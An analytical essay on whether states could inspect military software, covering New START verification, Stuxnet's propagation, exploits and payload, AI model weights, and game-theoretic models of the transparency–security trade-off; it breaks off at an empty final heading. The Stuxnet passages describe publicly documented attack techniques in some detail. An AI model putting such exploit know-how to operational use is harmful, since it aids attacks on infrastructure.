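# Inspection of Military Software and the Secrecy of Code, Exploits and AI Model Weights

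## What an inspector of military software would have to examine

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that outsiders can count, such as missiles, bombers, warheads and tanks. But a growing share of military capability is software, including code that breaks into an adversary's computers, programs that let weapons pick their own targets, and AI models. There is much less agreement on whether one state could inspect another's military software, and what its inspectors would examine, than on how to inspect a missile base.

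New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces, ran from February 2011 to February 2026 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. On ten of these, inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as their number stayed evident. Every missile also carried a unique identifier that inspectors could read. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, a satellite receiver had to place a silo within 12 seconds of arc of its declared position (about 370 metres in latitude), and a missile's length or diameter had to be within three percent of the declared figure.

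These measurements work on a silo but not on code. A file has no diameter, its location means little, and a copy is identical to the original. Inspectors who find one copy cannot tell whether there is another on a different state-owned computer. The international lawyer Roguski (2021) concludes in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons* that inspectors would therefore need access to the entire government network, and that no state would accept this.

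### Verification and inspection

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether another state is keeping an agreement. Inspection is the part of verification in which the inspected state gives the inspecting state, or a body acting for it, access to sites, objects or records. Inspections may follow a schedule, or a state may demand a challenge inspection when it suspects a breach.

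National technical means are a state's own methods of monitoring another state without being given access, such as satellites and signals interception. UNIDIR notes that the term is also a euphemism for everything that intelligence services collect. These methods work well for missiles. Under New START, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites to follow it. Satellites cannot photograph an exploit. Large AI models are a partial exception, because training them takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, expect states to monitor some of this by national technical means.

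According to UNIDIR's handbook, complete verifiability is neither achievable nor necessary, and the key test is whether a system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for others to act. That test is harder to pass for software, because a single hidden file may contain an entire capability, while a hidden missile would hardly change the balance between two sides with 1,550 warheads each.

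It also matters who is checking whom. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) criticize writers on AI for switching between two nuclear models without distinguishing them. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects states for civilian nuclear material diverted to weapons. In arms control verification, states that are often adversaries check each other's compliance with agreed limits. Military software mainly fits the arms control model, which has a severe standard of proof. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the label "treaty-grade" for checks that hold up even if the audited party takes every opportunity to deceive.

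### What the software consists of

An inspector would have to examine three kinds of object. The first is exploits and the cyber weapons that states build on them, which attack other people's computers. The second is weapon-control software, which runs inside a drone, missile or gun and can decide what it fires at. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites the UN definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Two drones may have identical hardware and differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's consent. The third kind is the AI model, together with the data and code that produced it. The categories overlap, since an AI model may do the targeting.

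No agreement in force provides for inspecting military code, exploits or AI model weights. Roguski found states sceptical of arms control for cyber weapons or opposed to it, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues treat an AI treaty as hypothetical. On autonomous weapons, a UN conference in November 2026 agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the instrument's legal status remains unsettled.

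### The parts of a cyber weapon

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. A maker who learns of the flaw can issue a patch, a change to the product that fixes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about and for which no patch exists.

Roguski divides a cyber weapon into three elements. The propagation method brings the code to the target computer, the exploit uses a vulnerability there to install the rest of the code, and the payload carries out the attacker's aim. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that targeted industrial equipment in Iran, had all three. The security company Symantec analyzed it in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011).

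Engineers usually keep the computers that program industrial controllers off the internet, so Stuxnet had to spread by other routes. It copied itself onto USB drives and moved through local networks using shared folders, the Windows print service and project files for Siemens engineering software. According to Roguski, an unsuspecting employee carried it into the Natanz nuclear facility on a USB drive.

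ICS-CERT's *Primary Stuxnet Advisory*, a US government notice, reports that Stuxnet used four zero-day exploits to break in, plus an older flaw that the Conficker worm had also exploited. One of the four made Windows run code automatically from a doctored shortcut file. An antivirus firm reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010, and Microsoft patched the shortcut flaw 46 days later. Another of the four exploited a flaw in the print service. A security magazine had published details of that flaw in April 2009, but Microsoft patched it only in September 2010, after Symantec had found Stuxnet using it. People in the field evidently use "zero-day" more loosely than its definition allows.

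By late September 2010 Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, most of which were not connected to the equipment its payload targeted. The payload looked for a particular Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters from one Finnish and one Iranian manufacturer. Frequency converters set the speed of motors. Stuxnet recorded the converters' output for about 13 days to confirm that the motors were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz before letting normal operation resume. About 27 days later it lowered the frequency to 2 hertz, then raised it to 1,064. Stuxnet hid its changes from any operator who checked the controller's program.

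An inspector would have to treat the three parts differently. Propagation methods vary with the target, and Roguski points out that most also have civilian uses. States also use exploits for police work and espionage, so finding one does not prove that a state has a weapon. The payload comes closest to revealing the software's purpose. In this case it contained instructions for changing the speed of a motor, which an inspector would find suspicious only if they knew what the motor drove.

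### Programs and weights

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language, with names for things and comments for colleagues. A compiler translates this text into compiled code, the instructions that a processor carries out, and most of the names and all of the comments are lost. Symantec's analysts had only the compiled form of Stuxnet, and numerous people worked on it for three months. The 13-day wait, for example, appears in the program as a counter that starts at 1,187,136, gains at most 60 a minute and has to reach 2,299,104, so the analysts had to calculate the number of days. Some blocks of code did have names, but most of these were misleading.

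That was hard but possible, because a program of this sort consists of steps. An expert with enough time can find the instruction that sets 1,410 hertz and explain what it does.

An AI model contains no such instruction. Its developers write training code, an ordinary readable program, and run it on training data, a large collection of examples. The program repeatedly has the model make a prediction, measures the error and slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers to reduce the error. The final numbers are the model weights. In a 2024 report on protecting AI models, the American research organisation RAND defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The working model consists of the weights and a comparatively short program that applies them to each new input.

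An inspector who opens a weights file sees billions of numbers, none of which stands for a rule such as "do not fire on ambulances". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to translate such networks into components that people can understand. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would universally accept. The paper contrasts this with nuclear verification, where trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. The training code and data are easier to read, but they record how the developers made the model, which does not establish what it learned.

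### Four claims a treaty might need checked

The evidence inspectors need depends on the claim they are checking. The easiest claim to prove is that a state has a particular weapon or piece of software, because one example is enough. The state can show inspectors a missile in its silo, an exploit that breaks into a test computer while they watch, or a model that answers their questions. The other important claims are denials, which are true only if no counterexample exists anywhere.

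If a state says it does not have a certain piece of software, a counterexample could be on any computer it controls. Inspectors would have to establish whether what the state has declared and shown is all that it has. Missile treaties eased the same problem by banning whole categories of missile. According to UNIDIR's handbook, a total ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because any specimen that turns up is a violation, and this encouraged negotiators to ban intermediate-range missiles outright in 1987. A ban on a class of exploit would likewise make any example that inspectors found a violation, but it would not make examples easier to find.

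A claim that a system cannot do something, such as fire without a human's consent or give useful help to someone designing a nerve agent, is hard to verify even if inspectors have the system in front of them. New START contained a small claim of this type. If the hosts declared that an object on the front of a missile was not nuclear, they could demonstrate it with a radiation detector, because the property was physical and measurable. A claim about software covers every input the system might ever receive, so one failure refutes it, but a thousand successful tests do not rule out a failure on the next input. *Position* (2026), a paper on what tests of behaviour can prove about AI, accepts that evaluators routinely verify bounded claims, such as robustness against specified inputs, but denies that a model's behaviour and documentation alone are enough to verify that it has no hidden objectives.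 Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas inspectors of chemical plants could ask whether a substance was present.

"We did not train Y" is a claim about the past. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a promise to filter particularly dangerous knowledge out of training data, and rates it as moderately easy to carry out but harder to verify. Inspectors might have to re-run part of the work that the state's chips had done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording cryptographic fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that its operator can later show that the declared work accounts for the traffic. The paper does not cover undeclared computers, which is a large gap because a state that wanted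 to train Y in secret would presumably use them. Closing the gap would again require proof that a state does not have something, in this case undeclared data centres.

### Secrets destroyed and secrets copied

Proving even the easy claim has a downside. Counting a missile's warheads under their covers doesn't change how the missile works, but an owner who shows software to an inspector can lose much more, in two ways.

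An exploit works only while the vulnerability it targets stays open. Roguski argues that a state that has seen the code can patch its systems and make the weapon useless. Model weights work as well after an inspection as before, but anyone who leaves with a copy of the file also has the capability, without having paid for the training. RAND describes direct access to the weights as access to the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

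The two risks, that an adversary will counter the software or copy it, can overlap. A state that has seen an exploit can patch its own systems, and might also use the exploit against others who have not yet patched theirs. Weapon-control software probably carries both risks, since an adversary who knows what the software classifies as a target can disguise its own vehicles, and can also copy the program.

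Still, exploits and model weights call for different precautions, because a glimpse of an exploit does much more harm than a glimpse of the weights. The shortcut flaw that Stuxnet exploited can be described in one sentence: Windows runs code from a doctored shortcut file. Anyone who heard that sentence would know where to start looking for a fix. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and an inspector who saw a thousandth of them would gain almost nothing useful.

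## Why a state that is keeping its word may still refuse inspection

A government that turns inspectors away probably has something to hide, but the secret need not be a forbidden weapon. An inspector who walks through a barracks to confirm that it holds no chemical shells also sees where the guards stand and how much ammunition is left. Access that proves compliance may also reveal information that would help an adversary in a conflict, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

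Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a theory of arms control on this problem. States spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, about 2.2 percent of world output. Two rivals could in principle negotiate the balance of power that an arms race would produce, and save the money. Coe and Vaynman consider fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals don't do this, incomplete because a state can let its rival inspect. With enough access, the rival would notice cheating at once, and neither side would have to trust the other. Inspectors' salaries are trivial compared with the price of an arms race, so states must be refusing inspection because of what the inspectors would learn.

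### Two states and a choice about openness

In the model, state B may arm and state A may monitor it. In each period the two divide something they both want, worth 1 in total. A either offers B a share or takes costly action against it, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions, support for a coup or an arms build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat all of these actions as one outcome, conflict, which ends the game. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to allow monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend money on trying to arm.

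If B's attempt to arm fails, B may try again in the next period. B reveals a successful attempt immediately, because it wants its new strength to count in the bargaining. A failed attempt stays secret unless A detects it, and A never detects an attempt that did not happen. The table gives the symbols, in slightly simplified notation, and their values in the example worked out below.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
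|---|---|---|
| δ | how much a payoff in the next period is worth today | 0.9 |
| k | what one attempt to arm costs B | 0.1 |
| λ | the chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.3 |
| τ(closed) | the chance that A detects an attempt by its own intelligence alone | 0 |
| τ(open), or τ for short | the chance that A detects an attempt when B is open to monitoring | varies |
| W_A(closed), W_B(closed) | what each state gets from conflict if B is unarmed and closed | 5 and 3 |
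| W_A(open), W_B(open) | what each state gets from conflict if B is unarmed and open | 5 + g and 3 − g |
| W_B(armed) | what B gets from conflict once it has newly armed | 8 |

The quantity g measures the trade-off as the amount that openness shifts from B to A if they end up in conflict. Coe and Vaynman assume that openness never helps B in a conflict, because B would publish any fact that made it stronger once known.

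Without a deal, B refuses inspection and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or resorts to conflict. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that B's secrecy does not hide the attempt, since A already expects it. B keeps inspectors out because letting them in would weaken it in a conflict, so its refusal is poor evidence of what it is doing.

In a deal, B promises not to arm, and in return A offers it a larger share than it would otherwise get. If the deal is closed, A relies on national technical means to check B's compliance. If it is open, B also admits inspectors, permits overflights or reports on its own activities.

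### The two requirements

Proposition 3 in the article sets out when an open deal can hold, using three more quantities. V_A and V_B are what the states expect if there is no deal. P_A and P_B are what they get if A catches B cheating and punishes it, with either conflict while B is still open or a return to having no deal, whichever A prefers. S = 1/(1 − δ) − P_A − P_B is the surplus the deal creates, where 1/(1 − δ) is the total value of all present and future periods.

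The first condition stops B from cheating while the inspectors are there:

δ × (λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ δλ × (W_B(armed) − P_B) − k

The right side is B's temptation to arm, which equals the chance of success times the gain from being armed, minus the cost of trying. The left side is B's expected loss from trying. B loses its reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. Better detection raises the left side. This inequality is the transparency requirement, and it sets a minimum for τ.

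The second condition keeps both states from walking out:

1 + δW_A(open) − k + δ × (λW_B(armed) + (1 − λ)V_B) ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A can break the deal by using what its inspectors have learned to start a conflict in the next period, which is worth δW_A(open). B can expel the inspectors and then try to arm, which costs k and yields W_B(armed) if it succeeds and V_B if it fails. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two states have already divided by the time B can expel the inspectors. If these amounts add up to more than the whole game is worth, no division can satisfy both states. Coe and Vaynman call the condition that they not exceed that value the security requirement. More intrusive monitoring raises W_A(open), so the requirement sets an upper limit on τ.

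Monitoring has a floor, below which the inspected state, B, would cheat, and a ceiling, above which the inspecting state, A, would gain more by exploiting the inspections than by honouring the deal. If the floor is higher than the ceiling, no level of monitoring satisfies both conditions and no deal is possible.

If openness did not weaken B in a conflict, there would always be a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Suppose B could arm very fast and A could respond only slowly. A would face that danger with or without a deal. With perfect monitoring, A would see any cheating begin and could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, so signing would add no risk. In the appendix's extended model, where both states can arm and both can be open, a severe trade-off on either side is enough to prevent a mutual deal.

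### A worked example

With δ at 0.9, the whole game is worth 10. If there is no deal and A tolerates B's attempts to arm, B can expect at least 5.57, because it can keep trying until it succeeds and then collect 8. B's share and the cost of the attempts would leave A with at most 4.16. A therefore chooses conflict, which gives it 5. Conflict gives B 3 and destroys the remaining 2, which a deal could save.

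A closed deal fails because B would cheat. With no detection, the left side of the first condition is 0.9 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.54, which is less than the right side, 0.27 × (8 − 3) − 0.1 = 1.25.

If B allows inspection, the left side becomes 0.54 + 1.26τ and the right side 1.25 + 0.27g. The second condition reduces to 9.45 + 0.9g ≤ 10, so a deal can survive only if g, the amount inspections shift from B to A, is no more than about 0.61. Whether that limit leaves enough room for inspection depends on how fast g grows as monitoring improves.

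| Shift from B to A in a conflict | Lowest τ that deters B | Highest τ that is safe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 0.56 | 1 | deal |
| g = 0.5τ | 0.63 | 1 | deal |
| g = 0.88τ | 0.69 | 0.69 | deal at a single point |
| g = 2τ | 0.99 | 0.31 | no deal |

The floor rises with g because the inspections also make A's promises less credible. A state that could take 5 + g by force cannot credibly promise its partner more than 5 − g, and a smaller reward makes 8 more attractive to B. In the bottom row, A would have to detect 99 percent of failed attempts to be sure of B's compliance, and inspections that thorough would leave B with about 1 in a conflict instead of 3. B would refuse them even if it had no wish to arm under a deal it could trust, and its refusal would leave both states worse off.

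### What makes the trade-off severe

How much access inspectors need depends on what the treaty limits. They need close access if the limited items are small, resemble civilian goods and can be made quickly in many places. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production requires a few large plants that work slowly. Weapons work is small, looks like ordinary explosives testing and could take place at any of a state's military bases, so inspectors would have to enter all of them. Coe and Vaynman also expect warships to be easier to limit without inspection than cyber weapons of similar effect, because warships are large and look unlike civilian ships.

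The harm from access depends on what else inspectors could learn from it. In a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant plants, they learn little that outsiders could not already find out. In a closed country, the same visit may expose the state of the army, the economy or the ruling circle. In principle, a neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would avoid this problem. But both states would have to believe that it was impartial and that no intelligence service had infiltrated it, and the record of inspections in Iraq gives them reason for doubt.

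### Iraq, warships and missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to verify that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. American intelligence could not have confirmed this from outside. Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

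Adequate inspections of Iraq had to include Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, whose job was both to conceal weapons programmes and to protect Saddam's life. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces, the office or similar sites. That pattern alone proves little, since the palaces were also large enough to hide weapons work. Captured recordings are better evidence, because on them Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman reject the view, held by many scholars, that he stayed ambiguous to deter Iran. They cite Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it and plenty against it. Senior American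 officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, in the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. By contrast, a factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscription could turn civilians into soldiers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, in part because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The government wanted to hide this weakness from France as well as from enemies, because Britain had guaranteed French security against Germany and ministers feared that France would stop believing in the guarantee.

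In the first round of talks on what became the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. Insiders named the proposal after Froot Loops, because in theory it covered the factory that made the cereal. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials gradually realized that they could not accept the proposal either, since it would let Soviet inspectors into plants that worked on stealth aircraft and radar.

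In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed permanent monitoring at a single production plant, with a sensor at the gate that would detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders also reconsidered what they had to lose. Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see the disorganization of Soviet divisions. The politicians outvoted him because they had concluded that most of what he wanted to hide was merely embarrassing. The final treaty included intrusive inspections but kept them away from key installations. According to Coe and Vaynman, the talks succeeded because both governments now thought the trade-off was mild.

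By one calculation, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. That share shows how important the cases are, but it does not show that the trade-off caused 40 percent of the spending. Three settings are also too few to establish how often the trade-off decides the outcome.

### Why cyber weapons fall where both problems are severe

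In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) look for the trade-off across a much larger set of weapons. They assess two properties of each technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much harm the monitoring does, because inspectors who examine a widely used technology will see a great deal that the treaty does not cover.

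They judge distinguishability by physical features, whether military and civilian versions come from the same development process, how states deploy them, and how fast one can become the other. They judge integration by the technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technology spreads.

The dataset covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms since the industrial revolution. Five of these (rockets, space technology, biotechnology, firearms and drones) changed so much that they appear twice, which makes 29 episodes.

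| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States reached many agreements by relying on their own intelligence or restricting inspections. |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States needed close inspection and could sometimes accept it. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 and drones since 2006. Almost no agreements. |

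Nuclear technology shows that states can accept inspection even when it has to be intrusive. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so no one can verify peaceful use without going inside. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's forces, so an inspector learns little about its tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed inspections with the United States in 1967, they worried that the Soviet Union would use them to steal industrial secrets from West German nuclear firms, but they did not raise any wider military risk.

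Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". Their main example is the failure of American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons, in three rounds between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American space shuttle. Inspections might have settled what each craft was for, but by then satellites guided weapons, gathered intelligence and served commercial shipping. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information such inspections disclosed could pose an unacceptable risk.

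Cyber weapons do badly on both questions. The online appendix by Vaynman and Volpe defines them as applications of information technology designed to break into computer systems or to deny, degrade or disrupt them. Security firms write similar code to test their customers' defences, and a test can become an attack as soon as someone changes the target. An agreement would therefore need very close monitoring. As for integration, Lin's *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons* notes that food, water, energy, transport, health care, finance and modern weapons all depend on information technology. An inspector who searched government computers for exploits would pass through many of the systems that support them. According to The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with Cyber Arms Control*, a ban on cyber weapons would be much harder to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention, whose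 members have never agreed on a verification protocol.

Exploits and model weights make the trade-off worse because the secret is the object under inspection. In the model, g therefore grows as inspectors look more closely. In Iraq and in the INF talks, the damaging secrets, such as a bodyguard's routine or the design of a permitted missile, were only near the weapons, and negotiators could hope to keep inspectors away from those secrets.

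### Who decides how much verification is enough?

Both studies explain refusal mainly by technology and military risk, while other scholars put domestic politics first. Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* traces nuclear test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that the assumptions about verification behind American policy shaped domestic debates in ways that hindered stable agreement. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) concludes from this history that adequate verification is a political settlement. Instruments have measurable limits, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

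Daley's example is the early 1963 dispute over inspections for a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban required visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Neither figure came from a scientific calculation. Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its effectiveness depended on geology and engineering, and each camp chose the assumptions that suited it. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

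Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics becomes an obstacle only because inspection is dangerous. If it were harmless, both governments could accept whatever level of access satisfied the most suspicious politician on either side. This is persuasive, but inspection is seldom harmless, and when it is dangerous, it matters a great deal who sets the standard. In the model, the floor follows from numbers that both states know, such as λ and W_B(armed), but real governments argue about those numbers. The appendix itself describes American hawks and doves as people with different estimates of how likely and how serious Soviet cheating would be. Gallagher's argument can therefore fit inside the model, with politics setting the floor and the trade-off determining whether a high floor rules out a deal. The gap of four visits between Khrushchev's offer and Washington's demand is hard to explain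 by espionage risk alone. Daley expects fears of espionage and political demands for certainty to reinforce each other in the case of AI.

Vaynman, who helped develop the model, has since put more weight on politics. *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when domestic upheaval makes a rival's intentions less certain. A state that was sure its rival would cheat now sees a chance that it won't, and risks an agreement if it can monitor closely. In this account, the INF Treaty owed much to uncertainty on both sides. American officials were unsure what the new Soviet leaders wanted, while advisers in Moscow were trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two explanations are compatible, since uncertainty may explain why the governments tried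 again, and safer inspections may explain why they could agree. But the treaty is weaker evidence for the trade-off than it first appears, because so much else changed between the two rounds.

### Do states simply want the advantage?

Vaynman notes that some scholars and officials object that states refuse arms control because they would rather win, but her book leaves the dispute aside. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government bent on superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. If both sides expect an arms race to leave one of them ahead, they can write that lead into an unequal treaty and save the expense of the race.

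This answer relies on the model's strong assumption that both states know everything except whether B has tried to arm, and so agree about who would win. Two governments that each expect to win would find no division that satisfies both, even if inspection revealed nothing. Such disagreement seems more likely over new software, whose military value nobody has measured, than over battleships.

A deal is also harder to sustain when being armed is worth more. If that value rises from 8 to 9.9 in the worked example, almost the whole amount at stake, the lowest detection rate that deters B climbs from 0.56 to 0.97, even if openness reveals nothing useful. The most that inspections can safely shift to A falls from 0.61 to 0.04. A deal is still possible in principle, but almost any leak would end it. Daley argues similarly that a state expecting a durable and decisive lead in advanced AI has little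 reason to join a monitoring scheme that would give its rivals warning.

### How far can the coding be trusted?

Vaynman and Volpe themselves graded the technologies as high or low, using their own judgment when the signs conflicted. As a precaution, they left out components and supporting technologies such as semiconductors, electricity and satellite navigation. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone with no agreement to limit them, which would have made the theory look stronger. They also describe five of the 29 episodes as neutral because they could not isolate the effect of technology. In three of the five (airships, railcars and torpedoes), the victors of a war had imposed the limits on the losers.

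Other choices are easier to dispute. The Biological Weapons Convention is an agreement in the dead zone, yet they count it in favour of their theory because its verification problems left it flawed. That is reasonable if the question is whether states can verify such an agreement, but less so if it is whether they will sign one. Apart from cyber weapons, the dead zone contains only four episodes, so the forecast for software rests on a few analogies.

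The two studies also explain an important case differently, although Vaynman co-wrote both. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces, but in 1972 they limited missile launchers in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to spy satellites, which by then could count Soviet silos. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to the rockets, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spaceflight and nuclear missiles in the early 1960s, but by the 1970s the two looked different. They cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that described these physical differences. Both changes probably helped, but if experts can read a well-documented case in two ways, a grade of "high" or "low" is quite uncertain.

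Vaynman and Volpe do not include AI among their 24 technologies, but they predict in their conclusion that it will end up in the dead zone, because military systems will resemble civilian ones and both armies and companies will use it for almost everything. They treat AI as a single technology, though a data centre and the file of weights it produces would probably get different grades for distinguishability. Daley places the data centres used for training somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Outsiders can find them, but the same cluster of chips may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so inspecting it could still expose a great deal.

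## Why an exploit loses its value when it is shown

Roguski's argument that inspection would make a cyber weapon useless, although it leaves a missile intact, has four steps:

1. Inspecting a cyber weapon means inspecting its code.
2. A state that knows the code can patch the vulnerability, or update its detection software to recognise the weapon.
3. The weapon then stops working against that state.
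4. The inspection has therefore disarmed the state that allowed it.

Roguski argues that a payload also loses its value when shown, because detection software can recognise it just as it can an exploit. If he is right, a treaty that only capped the number of exploits would work like a ban, since each side would lose the value of whatever it showed. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the harm from openness varies from case to case, and here it would equal almost the whole value of the weapon.

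The first three steps all have exceptions. In some, the owner still has something of value after the inspection, and in others the owner ends up worse off than Roguski supposes.

### How little an inspector needs to learn

An owner might try to avoid the first step by keeping the code closed and demonstrating the exploit on a test computer. This protects very little, because a zero-day is simply information, as Fidler observes in *Regulating the Zero-Day Vulnerability Trade*. An inspector who watches the demonstration learns which product is vulnerable, and a recording of what the exploit sent to the test computer would reveal most of the rest.

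Even the name of the product an exploit targets is a clue to finding the flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a study of how often people find the same flaw independently, mentions two well-known researchers who had been reporting flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner. Anyone who followed their work could guess that the scanner contained more flaws.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of real exploits, puts the median time from finding an exploitable vulnerability to finishing a working exploit at only 22 days. Writing a patch doesn't require a working exploit. The first step of Roguski's argument therefore claims more than it needs to, because an inspection that shows no code can still reveal enough for others to rebuild the exploit or patch the flaw. Even a cryptographic comparison of two stockpiles would have to hide which products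 the exploits attack.

### What a patch stops

Stockton and Golabek-Goldman, in *Curbing the Market for Cyber Weapons*, describe how a zero-day usually ends. The software's maker learns of the flaw, tells the public, releases a patch, and waits for owners to install it. Each stage takes time, and installation can take the longest. According to Herr and colleagues, users and organisations often put off installing patches for months or longer, so an exploit can still be useful after the patch is released.

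People in the trade call a publicly known flaw an n-day. Ablon and Bogart note that the vast majority of cyber operations use n-days. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) compares how the United States and China acquire exploits, based on about thirty interviews. It reports that China's government buyers put extra resources into keeping an exploit in use after the flaw has become public.

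Roguski's third step is therefore false as a general rule, but it is close to true for the targets that matter most. Ablon and Bogart explain that attackers need zero-days for organisations that patch promptly, but can attack careless ones through old flaws. A rival's military and intelligence networks presumably belong to the first group, and their operators would act at once on anything an inspection revealed. The exploit would still work against careless targets, but its owner could have attacked those through old flaws anyway.

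Some exploits can keep their value after they are shown. Of the 207 exploits in the RAND study, 13 attacked products whose makers no longer maintained them, so no patch would come. A state that learned of such an exploit would have to replace the product or shield it some other way. In another case, a company had copied flawed code from a Microsoft product into its own product, and the copy stayed vulnerable after Microsoft patched the original.

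A patch also doesn't remove a payload that is already running; it only closes the way in. Mulbry (2021), in *Arms Control 2.0*, reports that newer versions of Stuxnet went on damaging Iranian equipment for several weeks after Iran had discovered the program. This helps the inspected state less than it might, because inspectors who have seen the payload's code can search their own networks for it, which is the other half of Roguski's second step. They might find current operations and evidence of old ones, and the inspected state would then lose its present access as well as a future weapon.

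Modern defences make partial disclosure dangerous too. DeSombre Bernsen reports that attackers now often need an exploit chain, several exploits used in sequence, to have any effect on a well-protected system. If an inspection reveals one exploit in the chain, the whole chain fails until the owner finds a substitute.

The owner can usually find a replacement exploit, so "disarmed" is too strong if it means permanently disarmed. Replacements are inexpensive by military standards. Fidler cites a budget showing that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, set aside $25.1 million for covert purchases of vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2013. If that bought between 100 and 625 vulnerabilities, as one estimate has it, each cost roughly $40,000 to $250,000. Prices have probably risen since. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a flaw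 its finder sells for $100,000 may cost the final customer as much as $1 million.

The lost time is harder to make up. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that an exploit against a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of full-time work. RAND's figure of 22 days is much shorter because it leaves out the time spent finding the flaw. The inspecting state learns the flaw without doing that work, and the inspected state has to start searching for another. If inspectors came back every year, they would see many replacements soon after the owner had finished them.

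### The inspector who keeps the exploit

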